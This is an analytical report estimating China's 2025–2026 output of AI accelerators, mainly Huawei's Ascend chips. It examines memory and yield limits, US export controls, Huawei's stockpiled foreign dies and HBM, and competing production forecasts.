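# How fast China can increase its output of AI accelerators under memory and yield constraints

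## What is an AI accelerator made of, and what is supply elasticity?

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip for training or running artificial intelligence models. It is specialised for multiplying large grids of numbers, which it does far faster than a general-purpose processor. The American company Nvidia held about 90% of the Chinese market before the United States began to restrict sales in October 2022, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Chinese companies now design their own accelerators. The largest Chinese designer is Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company, which sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. Others include Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu.

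Buyers in China want more AI accelerators than they can get, and prices have risen. Huawei's Ascend 950PR card sold for about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 by September, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), which cites Reuters. In most industries, a price rise like that increases supply. How much and how soon it does so here depends on what goes into an accelerator and which of those inputs Chinese firms can obtain.

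### The parts and who makes them

People use "chip" for both a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, and the finished device with several dies inside. Production counts in "units" refer to the finished device.

The logic die does the computing. A factory prints many copies of it on a round silicon wafer and cuts them apart. Some copies have defects, and the share that works is the yield. A single logic die can be no larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power in one package put two or more dies side by side. Huawei's older Ascend 910B has one logic die, while its main product of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and the 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, each have two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that each die is roughly 665 mm² in the 910C and roughly 400 mm² in the 950. Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller to improve yield,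 because the chance that a die has no defects falls exponentially as its area increases.

A logic die needs a steady supply of data, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides. HBM is a vertical stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies that sits right beside the logic die and exchanges data with it over thousands of tiny wires. The two logic dies of the 910C share eight such stacks, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's large server system. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on making Ascend chips run language models faster, reports that each logic die has 64 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 1.6 terabytes a second.

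Logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and no computing function. This arrangement is called 2.5D packaging. A packaging failure is expensive because it also wastes the good logic dies and memory in the package.

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and relies on other companies for most of the manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now makes the logic dies. Many earlier dies came from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's most advanced contract chipmaker. TSMC made them for Sophgo, a Chinese firm that Epoch AI describes as a shell Huawei used to get around US controls. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, along with parts from the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Law, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI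 Chips*, 2025). Huawei had stockpiled both the dies and the memory parts. China's HBM suppliers are CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, and the smaller XMC, and both are only beginning to produce it in volume. Huawei uses memory under its own brand names in the 950 series and has not disclosed who makes it.

China's packaging specialist is SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC founded in 2014 with JCET, the country's top packaging firm. SMIC sold its stake in 2021, a move widely seen as a way to keep SJ out of reach of US restrictions, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026) reports that SJ had about 85% of China's 2.5D packaging market in 2024 and that a single "customer A" supplied 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. DIGITIMES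 lists Huawei among SJ's customers, but neither DIGITIMES nor TrendForce identifies Huawei as customer A. JCET and another packaging firm, Tongfu, compete with SJ. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that both are also building capacity to turn CXMT's memory wafers into finished HBM stacks.

### The US controls up to December 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the third of these rounds of controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which also describes the first two.

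- **October 2022.** The Bureau restricted sales to China of high-performance AI chips and of the machines that make advanced chips. It applied the chip controls to some products made outside the United States with American technology, and it limited the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.
- **October 2023.** It added more chipmaking machines, redrew the performance limits for chips, and extended the chip controls to more countries so that goods could not simply take a detour.
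- **December 2024.** It added further machines and, for the first time, HBM sold on its own. The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the memory provisions.

The HBM control covers any HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area. The Bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that figure. Because the Bureau also presumes denial when a company headquartered in China applies for a licence, the rule comes close to a complete ban on selling loose HBM to Chinese accelerator makers. The control includes HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, although Patel and colleagues describe it as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E.

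The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets a second threshold, 3.3. American and allied companies may send stacks below it to certain packaging sites, some of them in China, if they track every stack and get it back. Memory already mounted beside a processor falls under the rules for finished chips. The US government has reversed its decisions more than once on which of these Nvidia may sell to China, including on the reduced-performance H20 in 2025.

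### Why one missing part stops the line

A 910C needs two working logic dies and eight working stacks. Spare logic dies cannot stand in for a missing stack. Economists call this production in fixed proportions, and it gives a simple rule for output:

output = min(logic dies ÷ dies per unit, stacks ÷ stacks per unit)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Take an imaginary workshop with 100 good logic dies and 240 good stacks. The dies would do for 50 units and the stacks for 30, so the workshop makes 30 units and has 40 dies left over. Give it another 100 dies and it still makes 30. Give it 80 more stacks and it makes 40. Memory is the binding constraint, the input that runs out first, and it stays so until the workshop has 400 stacks. Past that point it is short of dies, and extra memory piles up instead. Losses in the final assembly come on top. If one package in five fails,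 which is what Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the original 30 units shrink to 24.

The rule simplifies how a real company operates. Unused dies can be stored, so one year's surplus can add to the next year's output. Packaging lines can also run short, in which case they need their own term inside the brackets. The recipe also holds only for a given design. Huawei can sell a one-die chip with half the memory, or design a chip around a different kind of memory, though a new design takes time and may be worse at some jobs.

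### Supply elasticity

The price elasticity of supply measures how strongly output responds to price:

E = (% change in quantity) ÷ (% change in price)

If the price of accelerators rises by 10% and makers respond by producing 5% more, the elasticity of supply, E, is 0.5. Economists call supply elastic when E is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. When E is zero, a higher price does not increase output.

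A product's supply elasticity depends on how long producers have to respond. Macmillan's *Elasticity of Supply*, a textbook chapter, treats time as the main determinant and distinguishes a market period, in which output is fixed, from a short run, in which firms work existing plants harder, and a long run, in which they build new ones. It gives computer chip plants as an example of slow supply, because building one can take up to a decade. For Chinese accelerators, the three periods look roughly like this.

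Over a few months, extra output can come only from dies and memory stacks already in storage, if there are any. Epoch AI assumes it takes five months from when a memory wafer enters the factory to when a finished accelerator comes out, so a price rise in January cannot lead to accelerators made from new wafers before summer.

Over one to two years, factories can change what they make. SMIC uses the same advanced production lines for phone processors and Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues argued that in 2025 it gave most of that capacity to phones and other products because small phone dies yield better and made more business sense. A higher accelerator price can reverse that decision. They estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that Ascend would need at most 20,000. Memory production is harder to switch. CXMT had plenty of lines for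 ordinary DRAM, but as of September 2025 it had not yet installed the equipment to convert them to HBM.

Over three years or more, companies can build factories and new firms can enter the market. Supply is most elastic over this period in textbook models, which assume that a firm with money can buy what it needs. Export controls weaken that assumption for China, because some of the necessary machines are not openly sold to Chinese buyers at any price.

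Supply is also likely to respond weakly if accelerator makers already buy much of the available memory. According to Macmillan's *The Elasticity of Supply*, supply is less elastic when an industry already buys a large share of the total supply of its inputs. When such an industry tries to grow, it bids up the price of those inputs. Huawei is a large buyer of Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that it takes 75% of CXMT's output in 2026. HBM from the grey market costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to Reuters' sources as relayed by TrendForce.

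An accelerator design uses HBM and logic dies in fixed proportions. In the extreme case where the supply of HBM cannot grow at all within the period and the design stays the same, the supply elasticity of finished accelerators is zero, however many more logic dies SMIC could make.

E measures how much more Huawei would have made at a higher price with everything else unchanged, so it can't be calculated by dividing output growth by the price rise. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output rises 88%, from 800,000 units in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, while the price of the 950PR rose by about a third. Dividing the two gives roughly 2.6, which would suggest very elastic supply. But Huawei had stockpiled much of the memory for those chips long before the price rose, and Reuters' sources attribute the price rises to more expensive memory.

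### Counting dies, units or computing power

Writers on Chinese chips switch between three measures of output, and the choice of measure can substantially change the apparent growth rate.

For example, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also published the work of Patel and colleagues, counted 2.9 million TSMC dies in Huawei's stock. That was enough for 800,000 of the one-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C, or 1.85 million units in total. Huawei would have had 2.9 million units if it had made only 910Bs, and 1.45 million if it had made only 910Cs. The amount of silicon and the total computing power are the same in each case.

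Analysts measure that power in H100-equivalents (H100e), using chips' published peak speeds. The H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Blablová and Rahman list 376 trillion for the 910B and 752 trillion for the 910C, or 0.38 and 0.76 H100e. All three ways of using the TSMC dies come to about 1.1 million H100e, before any packaging losses.

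The measures also diverge from one year to the next. The table takes Huawei's 2025 output from Patel and colleagues, who expected 805,000 units, including 653,000 910Cs, and treats the rest as 910Bs. The 2026 figures use Epoch AI's median estimate. The die counts, the 2025 computing power and the growth rates are calculated from those numbers.

| Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
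| Logic dies in finished units | 1.46 million | 3.0 million | 106% |
| Units | 805,000 | 1.5 million | 86% |
| H100-equivalents | 550,000 | 880,000 | 59% |

The number of dies grows fastest because output no longer includes the one-die 910B. Computing power grows slowest because most of the 2026 units are 950s, which each have about half the computing power of an H100, compared with three-quarters for a 910C. The 950's dies are also smaller, so the total area of working silicon rises by less than 50%. Area is a closer measure of what SMIC's factories have to produce.

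H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because they are based on peak speeds. Epoch AI rates Huawei's 950 on 8-bit arithmetic but the older 910C on 16-bit, because the 910C has no native support for the 8-bit format. Even a comparison between two Huawei chips therefore depends on a convention. The measure also leaves out memory speed and software quality. In tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which Blablová and Rahman cite, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with 76% according to its specifications.

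## How many AI accelerators does China make?

Huawei does not publish how many accelerators it makes, so every figure is either an outside estimate or an account of Huawei's plans. Published figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in June 2025 that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips that year. Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell more to China, gave the US government a report that put Huawei's 2025 sales at 1 million, according to The Wire China, a business magazine that reviewed the document.

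News reports also give figures for shipments and planned production. The shipment figures come from the market research firm IDC, whose data Reuters has seen. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) gives those for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026. Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei's production plans for 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises the Bloomberg story, and Epoch AI cites the Journal's.

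| Year | Source | What it counts | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Nvidia, in The Wire China | Huawei AI chips sold | Compilation of outside estimates | 200,000–450,000 |
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | Ascend units shipped, TSMC dies included | Supply-chain model | 507,000 |
| 2025 | US Commerce Secretary, in The Wire China | Advanced chips China could make | Testimony to Congress | 200,000 |
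| 2025 | Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | 910C units made | People familiar with Huawei's plans | about 300,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | Ascend units made | Supply-chain model | 800,000 |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Ascend units, TSMC dies included | Supply-chain model | 805,000 |
| 2025 | IDC, in Khaleej Times | Huawei units shipped in China | Shipment count | 812,000 |
| 2025 | Nvidia, in The Wire China | Huawei AI chips sold | Compilation of outside estimates | 1 million |
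| 2026 | Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | 910C units planned | People familiar with Huawei's plans | about 600,000 |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc | Logic dies for all Ascend chips, stock included | People familiar with Huawei's plans | up to 1.6 million |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, in Epoch AI | Ascend units to be shipped | Huawei's expectation | 1.5 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Ascend units made | Model of memory supply | 1.5 million |
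| 2026 | Epoch AI | H100-equivalents | Same model, with peak speeds | 880,000 |
| January–June 2026 | IDC, in TechNode | Huawei units shipped in China | Shipment count | 572,000 |

### Why the figures disagree

Three of the estimates for 2025 are within 12,000 units of each other. Patel and colleagues published a forecast in September 2025, and IDC's count of actual shipments was less than 1% higher. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is weaker confirmation, because Epoch AI takes much of its memory data from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. But the forecast and IDC's count together make a figure of about 800,000 fairly reliable. The 2024 figure is less reliable because no shipment count supports it.

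Patel and colleagues thought the government's estimate of 200,000 was "significantly off the mark", because SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. But the estimate could be roughly right if it excludes chips with foreign-made dies. Lutnick was talking about what China could make, and many of the dies in Huawei's 2025 accelerators were made by TSMC. If only 200,000 of the 812,000 units had Chinese-made dies, the other 612,000 would have needed at most 1.22 million TSMC dies. The 507,000 units of 2024 were mostly one-die 910Bs, so they needed fewer than 760,000. If one package in five failed, the two years together would have used about 2.5 million dies, which is within the 2.9 million that Huawei got from TSMC. So 200,000 could describe China's own production of finished chips, but it is far too low for the number Huawei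 had to sell.

In its report, Nvidia also estimated that SMIC alone would have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, and that production would reach 50,000 a month. That total covers only SMIC's production, so it isn't comparable to the figures for Huawei's whole output.

Patel and colleagues estimated that in 2025 Huawei had enough logic dies for 1.175 million accelerators but enough memory for only 805,000, so counting dies instead of finished units would have raised that year's figure by 46%. Their article is inconsistent about the size of this surplus, because in another passage they expected SMIC to produce the equivalent of 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs.

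In Bloomberg's figures for 2026, Huawei's planned 600,000 910Cs would use 1.2 million of the 1.6 million dies. The remaining 400,000 dies would make 200,000 two-die 950s or 400,000 one-die 910Bs, so the plan comes to between 800,000 and 1 million units. That is well short of the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million. Huawei may have raised its target, since Bloomberg's sources described the plan as of September 2025 and their figures depended on Huawei's internal yield estimates. For 2025, Bloomberg gives roughly 300,000 910Cs, while Patel and colleagues give 653,000. Counting dies as chips would produce a roughly twofold gap like this, but neither account contains evidence of that mistake.

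Most of the people producing these estimates want something from US policy. Nvidia told the government that if it stayed shut out of China, "Huawei production and sales will soar". According to The Wire China, Nvidia did no modelling of its own and took its numbers from SemiAnalysis, several Wall Street firms and a Washington think tank. Gregory Allen, an expert on semiconductor export controls who supports the controls, told the magazine that Nvidia was trying to scare policymakers. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, noted that Nvidia cited Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made dies as evidence of Huawei's strength. He asked why Huawei would go to TSMC if it could make that many dies itself.

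The Commerce Department runs the export controls, and low Chinese output is evidence that they work. SemiAnalysis argues for stricter controls on memory. A source's interests or policy views don't determine whether its count is right. For Huawei's 2025 supply, Nvidia's estimate of one million was much closer to IDC's later finding than the government's estimate of 200,000.

### Epoch AI's 2026 total, product by product

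Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how much memory of each kind Huawei could get and which chip each kind fits. The unit counts in this table are its median estimates. The last column counts a 910C as 0.76 H100e and either version of the 950 as 0.51 H100e.

| Product | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
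| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, and the small difference probably comes from rounding in the chips' speeds.

Each row rests on a different kind of evidence. The 750,000 for the 950PR, a chip for the stage when a model reads the user's prompt, is the number Huawei planned to ship, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI judged that Chinese memory makers could supply that many. Half of the total therefore comes from Huawei's own plans. The Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million is also what Huawei expects, so its close match with the total is weaker confirmation than it seems.

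Epoch AI estimated the 910C row from the stockpile of HBM. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2024, or 10.4 million. Production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of these, including stacks lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 910Cs, at eight stacks per chip and with a fifth of packages failing. Epoch AI then added 150,000 chips, assuming that smuggled memory had gone into the 2025 chips and left more of the stockpile for 2026.

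The estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory depends heavily on timing. The 950DT is the version with HBM, for the later stage in which a model generates its answer, and Huawei scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI assumed that CXMT reaches its reported HBM capacity for the year only in December, and it applied its five-month lag between memory wafer and finished accelerator. These two assumptions cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so it would be much higher if CXMT ramped up earlier. Epoch AI also assumed that Huawei ships the 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory. If Huawei ships the 144-gigabyte version instead, the same memory is enough for at most 160,000.

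The estimate in the last row, which accounts for only 5% of the units, has the weakest support. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and describes the result as highly speculative.

Excluding the 950PR, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 750,000 accelerators, fewer than the 800,000 it made in 2025. All the growth in Epoch AI's estimate therefore comes from the 950PR, which does not use HBM. The 950PR also explains most of the difference between this estimate and the forecast by Patel and colleagues, who predicted in 2025 that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, close to Epoch AI's figure for the 950DT. They considered slower memory, but thought it unsuitable for leading language models and left it out of their forecast.

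For comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output would have 3.8% of the computing power of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that share rises to only 6%, or about 1.4 million H100e if Nvidia's output is as expected.

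### Do shipments in 2026 support 1.5 million?

The most useful test is IDC's count for January to June 2026, which Reuters reported in October. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. To reach 1.5 million for the year, it would have to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first.

Huawei made a similarly large jump in 2025. If it shipped 300,000 units in the first half of that year, it shipped about 512,000 in the second. The same growth rate between halves would bring the 2026 total to 1.55 million. But the figure for the first half of 2025 is only given as "more than 300,000", and if it was actually 350,000, the same calculation gives 1.33 million. If Huawei ships the same number in both halves of 2026, the total is 1.14 million.

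Huawei may not be able to repeat 2025, when it could draw on large stocks of foreign memory. Those stocks are running down in 2026. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that buyers could no longer get the 910C. Strong demand alone might explain this, but Huawei might also have nearly used up its memory for the chip. The 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter, so some of the units Huawei makes in 2026 will probably reach customers in 2027. A reasonable range for 2026 shipments seems to be 1.2 to 1.5 million, with Epoch AI's median at the top. Production could be somewhat higher.

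Huawei's own statements are less informative. At its annual conference in September, it said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 910C "supernodes", sets of server racks that work as one machine, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix design, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. This is a minimum for all the 910Cs ever delivered, since Huawei can also sell the chip in smaller systems. It is consistent with the estimates of 600,000 or more for 2025 but doesn't help decide between the totals for 2026.

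ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, also said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to establish. IDC's figures show Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, when it shipped 678,000 units. Huawei may have overtaken it since, because Nvidia's shipments were down 44% from a year earlier. IDC did not break Nvidia's figure down by product, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

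### Cambricon and the other designers

Huawei accounts for about half of the accelerators that Chinese companies ship. IDC's figures give a fair picture of the rest. For several companies Reuters reported only a percentage, so their unit numbers below are calculated from IDC's totals. Those totals are 1.65 million Chinese accelerators in 2025 and a market of about 2 million accelerators from all countries in the first half of 2026.

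| Designer | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | about 60,000 |
| MetaX | about 65,000 | no figure |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | no figure |

Cambricon had by far the most ambitious plan. Bloomberg reported that it aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including as many as 300,000 of its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives reasons to doubt the target that have held up well. SMIC makes Cambricon's chips, and only about 20% of the largest dies worked. Cambricon also competes with Huawei for capacity on SMIC's advanced lines, and it needs HBM.

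Cambricon had shipped about 100,000 accelerators by the end of June, so it would have to ship another 400,000 in the second half to reach 500,000. Its revenue makes that extremely unlikely. According to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026), revenue was 3.53 billion yuan in the third quarter and 9.53 billion in the first nine months. First-half revenue was therefore about 6 billion yuan, or roughly 60,000 yuan per accelerator. At that price, 500,000 accelerators would bring in 30 billion yuan, and Cambricon would have to earn more than 20 billion of it in the last three months of the year.

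At the same price, third-quarter shipments would be about 59,000 and the nine-month total about 160,000. If the fourth quarter is like the third, Cambricon will ship around 220,000 for the year, nearly double its 2025 total. The estimate is rough, because IDC's share is rounded and the mix of products may have changed, but it would have to be too low by more than a factor of two for Cambricon to reach its target.

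Cambricon may have made, or at least bought, a good deal more than it has sold. Its inventory rose from 4.94 billion yuan at the start of the year to 11.67 billion at the end of September, and its advance payments to suppliers quadrupled to 3.04 billion, according to 李 (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*. Companies normally record inventory at cost, which for a profitable chipmaker is well below the selling price, so this stock is worth more than everything Cambricon sold in nine months. It could consist of finished accelerators, or of dies or memory that can't be used until the other arrives. Tom's Hardware had warned that part of the 2026 output might sit idle until memory arrived. Cambricon seems to expect most of its growth later, since it has set a revenue target of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028 combined, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*.

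Alibaba's T-Head is larger than Cambricon but gets less attention, perhaps because it isn't separately listed on a stock market and its chips go into Alibaba's own cloud. Sources close to Alibaba told China Daily that T-Head had shipped "several hundred thousand" Zhenwu chips in total, serving more than 400 clients through Alibaba Cloud. China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* puts Baidu's shipments in the same range. That range is consistent with IDC's figure of 265,000 for T-Head in 2025, but harder to reconcile with its 116,000 for Baidu's Kunlunxin unless Baidu's total includes several earlier years. In the first half of 2026, T-Head shipped only slightly more than half its 2025 total, so it has grown much more slowly than Huawei or Cambricon.

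The smaller companies report revenue rather than units. According to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), third-quarter revenue was 1.5 billion yuan at MetaX and 1.55 billion yuan at Moore Threads. That was more than four times as much as a year earlier for MetaX and nearly nineteen times as much for Moore Threads. If their accelerators cost about as much as Cambricon's, each company shipped about 25,000 in the quarter. Their prices may well differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Hygon's revenue was much larger, at 14.96 billion yuan for nine months, but Hygon also sells general-purpose server processors, so the total doesn't show how many accelerators it makes.

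### The national total

The best figure for 2025 is IDC's 1.65 million units from all Chinese designers. The 2026 total has to be estimated from partial data. In the first half of the year, Huawei, T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon had 47% of the market and Nvidia had 34%. AMD and the smaller Chinese companies had the other 19%. AMD had 4% in 2025, and if it kept that share, Chinese designers shipped about 1.25 million units in six months, or 2.5 million a year at the same rate. If Huawei alone speeds up and reaches 1.5 million for the year, the total is nearly 2.9 million. If the smaller companies ship nothing and there is no growth in the second half, the total is 1.9 million. The evidence is consistent with a national total of 2 to 3 million units in 2026, probably a little above 2.5 million.

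Two published forecasts are at the edge of this range or outside it. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million "high-end cloud AI accelerators" in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. This implies only 900,000 in 2025, so DIGITIMES must be leaving out hundreds of thousands of the cards that IDC counts, presumably the less powerful ones. Its forecast is compatible with a total of 2.5 million under IDC's broader definition.

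The other forecast is hard to reconcile with the shipment data. Zhang relays Chinese media reports that the research firm TrendForce expects China's shipments of high-end AI chips to reach 5 million in 2026, up 83%. That implies 2.7 million in 2025, over a million more than IDC found for all Chinese designers. If the 5 million were all Chinese accelerators, the companies would have to ship about 3.75 million in the second half of 2026, three times as many as in the first. TrendForce may be including foreign chips or using a different unit, so the forecast can't be used as an estimate of Chinese output until its definition is clear.

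IDC also sorts accelerators by brand, so its total includes chips with foreign dies or memory. The number that Chinese factories could have produced without foreign parts is smaller.

Computing power is harder to add up because the smaller designers' products vary so much. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei provides 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, though it ships only about half the units. On that assumption, Huawei's 880,000 H100e implies a national total of about 1.1 million in 2026, just under 5% of what Nvidia alone is expected to ship.

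## How much of the output depends on foreign parts?

Almost every accelerator that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 probably contained foreign memory, and most probably had logic dies from TSMC. Huawei bought most of these parts before US controls closed its supply routes, so it was using up a stock that it can't easily refill. By 2026 foreign logic dies matter much less, because SMIC can make replacements, but about a third of the units in Epoch AI's estimate for that year still depend on foreign memory.

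### The dies from TSMC

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, when the first Trump administration tightened trade restrictions on the company. At the time, Huawei was planning to have TSMC produce a 7 nm accelerator, according to *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), a think-tank report attached to congressional testimony. The export controls of 2022 and 2023 were meant to cut off every other Chinese designer of advanced AI chips from TSMC as well.

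Huawei got its dies anyway, through companies that placed orders in their own names. The one that came to light was Sophgo, which had ordered chips from TSMC that were identical to one inside a Huawei 910B. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo in October 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), which relays Reuters' reporting on both the chips and the halt. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and Reuters could not determine how the die ended up in Huawei's product.

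Estimates of how many dies Huawei got this way have changed a lot. In autumn 2024 SemiAnalysis wrote of "thousands" of wafers, which it considered fairly few compared with SMIC's output. By April 2025 it had concluded that TSMC made the vast majority of all 910Bs and 910Cs. Its *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the purchases at about $500 million of wafers and 2.9 million dies. A wafer holds roughly 80 dies of this size by Allen's count, so 2.9 million good ones would take at least 36,000 wafers.

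US officials gave Allen a lower number, "more than 2 million". That is a minimum, so the two counts don't contradict each other. Patel and colleagues' unit counts for 2024 and 2025 imply that the finished accelerators contained between 2.0 and 2.2 million logic dies. If one package in five failed, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million. A stock of 2.9 million dies would have covered every Ascend from both years without any from SMIC, while a stock of 2 million would have covered between 70% and 80% of them.

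TechInsights (2025) announced in August of that year that it had completed its first teardown analyses of Huawei's 910C. It found TSMC dies and HBM2E memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’*, a summary of Bloomberg's story. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports TSMC's reply that the die was the same one analysts had examined in October 2024, and that it had halted production and sales since then. The teardown is therefore consistent with Huawei drawing on a stockpile, and isn't evidence that TSMC was still supplying Huawei in 2025.

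The available samples don't establish what share of Huawei's 910Cs contained dies made in Taiwan by TSMC. Patel, Nishball and Xie say that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies. If half of Huawei's chips had contained SMIC dies, five chips picked at random would all have TSMC dies only about 3% of the time, so a low TSMC share is unlikely. But the samples weren't chosen at random, and they all date from August 2025 or earlier, when Huawei had the most stockpiled TSMC dies left to use.

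SMIC's dies must have become important soon afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that, on SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei would have run out of dies by late 2025 if SMIC had not raised its output. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Making the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would take more than a million dies, including those lost in failed packages. Huawei can't have had enough TSMC dies for all of these and everything it made earlier.

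The Commerce Department tried to close this route in January 2025 with the Foundry Rule, which lets TSMC and its competitors make advanced chips only for approved designers. Allen thought it would probably work, though an approved company might still be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour, which they could not verify, that Huawei was getting wafers through another firm.

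Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has also used TSMC, through shell companies, to make server processors and the switches that link accelerators together. Counts of accelerators don't include these parts, but Huawei needs them to build large systems, and every wafer of them that TSMC makes leaves SMIC with more capacity for Ascend dies.

### Thirteen million stacks of memory

Chinese companies had months of warning about the HBM controls. Bloomberg reported the plan in the summer of 2024, but the rule came out only in December. Allen called this slow process "an egregious failure". Samsung had HBM to sell because it had won little business from Western accelerator makers.

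Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly to China, and 13 million including other suppliers and routes. Samsung shipped seven million of its stacks in the month between the rule's announcement and the deadline for full compliance. With eight stacks in each 910C and a fifth of packages failing, that month's shipments would be enough for 700,000 accelerators, more than the number of 910Cs Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in 2025.

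Epoch AI also uses the figure of 13 million stacks, but it appears to come from SemiAnalysis, so it isn't a second count. The best independent support is a vague account from industry sources, who told Allen that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a full year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. Huawei's presumed share of the 13 million stacks would be enough for about a million 910Cs, roughly a year's production.

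### How long the stockpile lasts

Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 more 910Cs from the stockpile depends on how much memory Huawei had already used by the start of 2026. It assumes that from late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight:

300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8 = 6.08 million stacks in finished units

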